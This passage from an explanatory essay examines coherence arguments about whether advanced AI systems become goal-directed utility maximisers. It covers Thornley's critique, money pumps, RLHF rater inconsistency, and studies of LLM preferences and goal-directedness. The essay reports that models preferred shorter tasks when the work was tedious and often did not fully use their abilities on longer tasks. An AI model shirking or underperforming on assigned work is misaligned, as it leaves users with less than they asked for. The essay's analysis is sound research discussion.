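Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the coherence argument rules out no behaviour. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that little can be inferred from coherence alone about what goals an advanced AI system would have.

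Redescribing outcomes without limit like this would also have excused Mr. S. An observer can prevent it by deciding in advance what counts as an outcome. If the robot's owner judges it by how much electricity it uses and how many floors it cleans, the twitching is wasteful, whatever utility function someone invents for it afterwards. But the observer then has to show that the robot cares about electricity or floors, which its twitching doesn't show.

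Grace replies in the AI Impacts essay that coherence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably move once its passengers settle their argument. A twitching robot with conflicting preferences might likewise change its behaviour, even though a utility function already fits every twitch.

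Grace adds that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. For example, a system that starts out wanting money or points is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of twitches. Both replies assume that the system already has something like preferences. She accepts that the argument may not apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways.

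### The missing theorem

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Writers on AI safety have often said that such theorems exist and prove the case for coherence.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates its axioms. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments link inconsistency to loss, but they are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson also uses them to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced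 systems will do.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from exploitation as the woman with the law and orchestra offers did, by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. If AI systems can follow the policy, the threat of exploitation gives them no reason to complete their preferences.

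Yudkowsky replied that the ordinary money pump rules out cyclic preferences, and that if an agent cannot compare two options, an exploiter could swap them in whichever direction completed another pump. These two steps would establish transitivity and completeness, and the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that the policy blocks the second step. Shah thought the mistake was harmless, because writers only had to add that the agent's preferences were complete and transitive. Thornley disagreed, since those two properties are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

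The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Sami Petersen replied in 2023 with a rule for making a series of choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that this rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Critics also argue that Thornley's policy can fail when chance decides which options come up. Suppose a coin toss decides which options the woman with the two job offers gets. If it lands heads, she can have the law job with a $500 bonus or the orchestra job without one. If it lands tails, she can have the orchestra job with the bonus or the law job without it. She has no preference in either case, so she might take the orchestra job on heads and the law job on tails. That gives her an even chance of each job and no bonus. The opposite choices would have given her the same chance of each job,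 plus the bonus. The policy allows this because she never takes a job she ranks below one she has turned down.

Thornley answers that chance can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than if it had chosen differently. But this woman could have seen before the toss that one plan was better, so her loss is not just bad luck. She can avoid it by comparing whole plans in advance, without having to rank the jobs. The more choices she plans for this way, though, the more she will behave like someone with a fixed rate of exchange between the jobs. So the objection somewhat supports the idea that capable planners will come to look like utility maximisers.

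Thornley concedes that standard training may produce systems that maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that systems which don't may still be dangerous. Developers may also be able to train systems to do something other than maximise expected utility. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems that would obey absolute constraints, and points out that coherence arguments assume the training reward depends only on the value of outcomes. That assumption is false if developers reward a system for respecting a constraint.

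### A program that values nothing

Consistency can also have a cause that involves no goals. This program takes two lines:

1. Read the budget and the prices of the two goods.
2. Spend half the budget on each good.

If the program has the shopper's budget of 10 a day, it buys 2.5 apples and 5 pears on Monday, when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, so it buys 5 apples and 2.5 pears. Each basket would have cost 12.5 on the other day, more than the program had to spend, so its purchases do not conflict.

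The program's choices would not conflict at any other prices either. When two amounts add up to a fixed total, their product is largest when they are equal. Spending half the budget on each good therefore always buys the basket with the highest possible product of apples and pears. Because the choices maximise a utility function, they satisfy GARP, and the program's CCEI is 1. That is higher than the score of the average Dutch adult, or of anyone who has made an inconsistent choice.

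Yet the program values neither apples nor pears. If the shop replaced the pears with gravel, it would spend half its money on gravel. It never multiplies the two quantities, and it would not detect that the basket got lost on the way home. It doesn't have the goal of equal spending either, because it would do nothing about a cashier who overcharged for the apples. A person might divide her food budget in the same way, and her purchases could be identical to the program's until the pears were rotten, when she would stop buying them.

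Simple rules can also pass broader tests. A program that picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet would produce a complete and transitive ranking of all 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study. Language models clearly do more than this, since they tend to rank saving lives above receiving money, but they could have learned that ranking from how people write about lives and money. A low rate of cycles does not show whether the ranking guides anything a model does besides answering the questions.

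### Orderly answers in each setting

The students in Ariely and colleagues' study gave prices that were orderly relative to one another but started from an arbitrary number. Someone who saw only one student's prices could mistake that order for a sign of stable underlying preferences, and someone who saw only one conversation with a model could make the same mistake. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked each question in a fresh session because they found that a model often adjusts its answers to fit what it has already said in a conversation. Its later answers may therefore follow from the first one, and a different first answer could lead to a different but equally orderly set.

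The models that Trhlik and colleagues tested resemble the students too, because their rankings held fairly steady across writing tasks while their rates of exchange changed. Removing the writing task and asking only the bare question, as most earlier studies had done, does not reveal a model's underlying preferences. When comparing countries, all five models leaned further towards richer ones than their own average if given the bare question, and further towards poorer ones if writing a video script. Of the five settings, the bare question produced the second most unusual rankings of the 50 outcomes, after the Reddit post.

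*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 ways of asking models to choose between arbitrary items such as names, cities and numbers. Models favored the item presented first more strongly when the prompt used decisive or judgmental wording than when it asked about beauty or feelings.

### Learning from constructed preferences

Developers train many models on judgments that people may have formed only when asked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

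*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these ratings do not express a preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version as 0.

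When the same person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what each person could reasonably have had an opinion about.

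The inconsistent raters also disagreed with the others about what was harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the reward models.

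Training can produce consistency that the raters never had. Suppose people prefer response A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and C to A two-thirds of the time. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, and rankings by score are always transitive, so the model cannot represent this cycle. The scores that fit best are equal, which makes the raters' conflict look like indifference.

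Completeness can arise in the same way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually make people pick one of two responses, even ones they cannot compare. Someone who cannot rank an honest answer against a kind one must still choose, and the choice is recorded as a preference.

A model's consistency is poor evidence of an agent behind it, since the training method could have produced that consistency by itself. This doesn't prove that a trained model lacks goals. People also get many of their preferences from parents and advertisers, and preferences they form on the spot can become stable with experience.

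### Copying human biases

Models can also pick up inconsistency from people's choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two fairly old models, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models were given examples of people's choices, such as 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. The models still tended to favour Tenits when they chose between a sure payment and a lottery.

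The models responded to the example, but they copied it less often when copying cost more. In a version where people did seem to prefer one currency, 37.5% of the models' runs followed that preference when it cost nothing, and 17% did so when it halved the expected payment.

Another experiment tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The researchers told the models about a fictitious study in which people were either loss-averse or the reverse, then asked them to accept or reject bets on a coin toss. Qwen gave losses about 74% more weight than gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 6% less after reading about people with the opposite tendency. GPT-4o shifted in the same directions, but less. The size of the fictitious study, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

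GPT-4o also copied loss aversion from a real scientific abstract that presented it as a bias. It gave losses about 79% more weight than gains after reading the abstract, compared with 9% without it. This is weaker evidence of mindless copying than the result from the fictitious study, because the researchers told the models to use only the information provided, which they did not do in the fictitious study.

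A loss-averse model can still be consistent. Within one conversation, a single weight on losses might explain all its answers, and an economist could fit a utility function to them. If the prompt contained a different study, the economist would have to fit a different function to the same model's answers.

### Telling goals from rules

The half-and-half program suggests how to look for agency. Compare it with a person who wants fruit and happens to spend half her money on each kind:

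| Change | The person | The program |
|---|---|---|
| She or it moves to a new shop | Keeps buying fruit | Keeps dividing the budget |
| Someone asks what she or it wants | Says fruit, and acts on it | Cannot answer |
| The shop changes its sign | Buys the same | Buys the same |
| The pears are rotten | Buys other fruit | Buys the pears |
| The shop is closed | Looks for another | Stops |

The case for agency is stronger when the same goal explains all of a system's responses, including its responses to new situations. Stability is not enough to show agency, because the program handles the new shop and the new sign perfectly. Persistence is not enough either, since even a thermostat keeps heating a room when someone opens a window.

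The experiments with writing tasks tested models for stability. The experiments with gradually improved outcomes, labels and inferior options tested whether models respond only to relevant changes, and the models often failed these tests.

### What models say and what they do

Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to general questions of principle with their choices in particular cases. They might ask a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then put it in control of a car that can swerve away from five pedestrians and hit someone else. They asked 23 general questions in ten wordings each. The chance that a model followed a given principle differed between the general question and the particular cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

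Not all of these gaps are inconsistencies. In one version the car would hit two people instead of one, which is a good reason to reconsider. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the model then had to choose a partner as a character called Peter. A model could answer that most people put looks first and have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself.

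Wang and colleagues add that the choices were hypothetical. In their own study, models had to do the tasks they picked. The models more often chose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also nearly always preferred questions designed to draw out the kind of writing they produced when told to write anything they liked. The researchers see these results as signs of preferences that nobody deliberately trained into the models, since developers want models to do tedious work.

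A choice is more than talk when the model has to do the task it picks, but the work is a burden only if the model minds it. The half-and-half program also receives the basket it picks. And if a model tends to write about memory and silence when left alone, the same habit could lead it to pick questions about them, whether or not it wants to discuss them. Wang and colleagues could not check how much of this was present before the models learned to act as assistants, because they had no access to the earlier versions.

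Some evidence suggests that models' judgments are becoming more consistent. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, first without naming the values behind each action and then with the values stated. Larger models, and those with more training to follow human preferences, generally changed their decisions less. The models only gave written answers, so the results don't show that they act on these more consistent judgments.

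### Obstacles and effort

If a model wants one outcome more than another, it should work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in 2026 by using models' preferences as an incentive to do better work and, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. This is some of the most direct evidence against treating a model's preference ranking as a list of its goals, although a model that already does its best on every task has no extra effort to give.

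*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability. It estimates a model's abilities from smaller tasks, then checks whether the model uses them in a longer task that requires several of them. A model gets a low score if it can measure accurately but doesn't do so when the longer task depends on it. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though newer ones may do better.

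*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) interferes with a model while it is writing a program. If the next step is to count the words that begin with a vowel, the researchers might start that line with something unhelpful, such as "0 +". The model often wrote nonsense on the line and moved on to the next step. In some failed cases, it recovered when the researchers doubled the influence of parts of its network that seemed to carry the goal. This suggests that the model, unlike the half-and-half program, internally tracks what it is doing. But its goals are steps in a task that someone else set, and they may last only as long as the task.

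These studies tested different goals in different models, so their results cannot be combined to judge any one system. A stronger experiment would test whether a single preference that a model states consistently also affects how it acts. Researchers could use many prompts to ask a model which of several charities should receive a real donation, and keep only the rankings that stayed the same. Later, in an unrelated job, the quality of the model's work would decide whether a particular charity got the money. The researchers would block the easiest way of doing the job, change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the charities, and in some runs tell the model that the donation had already gone through.

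A model that cared about the donation would work harder for the charities it ranked higher and look for another way to get them the money if the first was blocked. It would lose that extra motivation once the money had arrived. If it worked equally hard every time, its ranking of charities would only describe how it answers questions. It might still have another goal, such as doing every assigned job well, but the researchers would have to test for that separately.
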